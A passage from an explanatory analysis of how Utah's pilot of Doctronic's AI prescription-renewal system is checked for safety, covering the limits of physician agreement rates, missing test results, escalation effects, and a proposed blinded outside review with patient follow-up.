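If physicians caught only 80% of the AI's errors, 250 clean reviews would put the upper limit on its error rate at 1.5%, not 1.2%. The agreement doesn't require physicians to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's, so some may go along with the AI's decision. A disagreement can also mean that the physician was wrong or that the AI was too cautious.

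Errors that neither the AI nor the reviewing physician can see are a bigger problem. The *Policy Memorandum* lists what a record of dispensed prescriptions may leave out, including recent blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital notes. Suppose 1% of patients should stop taking their drug because of a test result that neither has. The first 250 patients would include two or three of them on average. The AI and the physician would both approve those renewals, and agreement could be 100%. Reviewing more cases would not reveal the problem, because the test would count these renewals as successes.

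The memorandum's main reply is that ordinary practice has the same weakness. Clinicians often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most US states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The memorandum adds that missed medication does harm, so refusing a renewal is not necessarily safer. This is a fair argument if the aim is to match ordinary care. But the memorandum concedes that an emergency department or local pharmacy has other information, and that missing records matter most for chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

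The agreement rate also covers only the cases that the AI did not pass to a physician. Passing on difficult requests is a sensible precaution, but it should raise agreement on the rest. If Doctronic later loosened the rules so that the AI completed more than a quarter of requests, the new cases would probably be harder, and the old agreement rate would no longer apply.

The state could test safety better by giving outside clinicians a random sample of the AI's renewals in each higher-risk group, along with the patients' recent test results and notes. The clinicians would decide whether to renew before seeing the AI's answer. The state could also follow the patients for several months and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The pilot is meant to track safety outcomes and whether people keep taking their medicine, according to the state's launch announcement, *Utah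 and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But serious harm from a routine renewal should be rare, so a few hundred patients would be far too few to show that the AI's renewals cause no more serious harm than physicians' renewals do.
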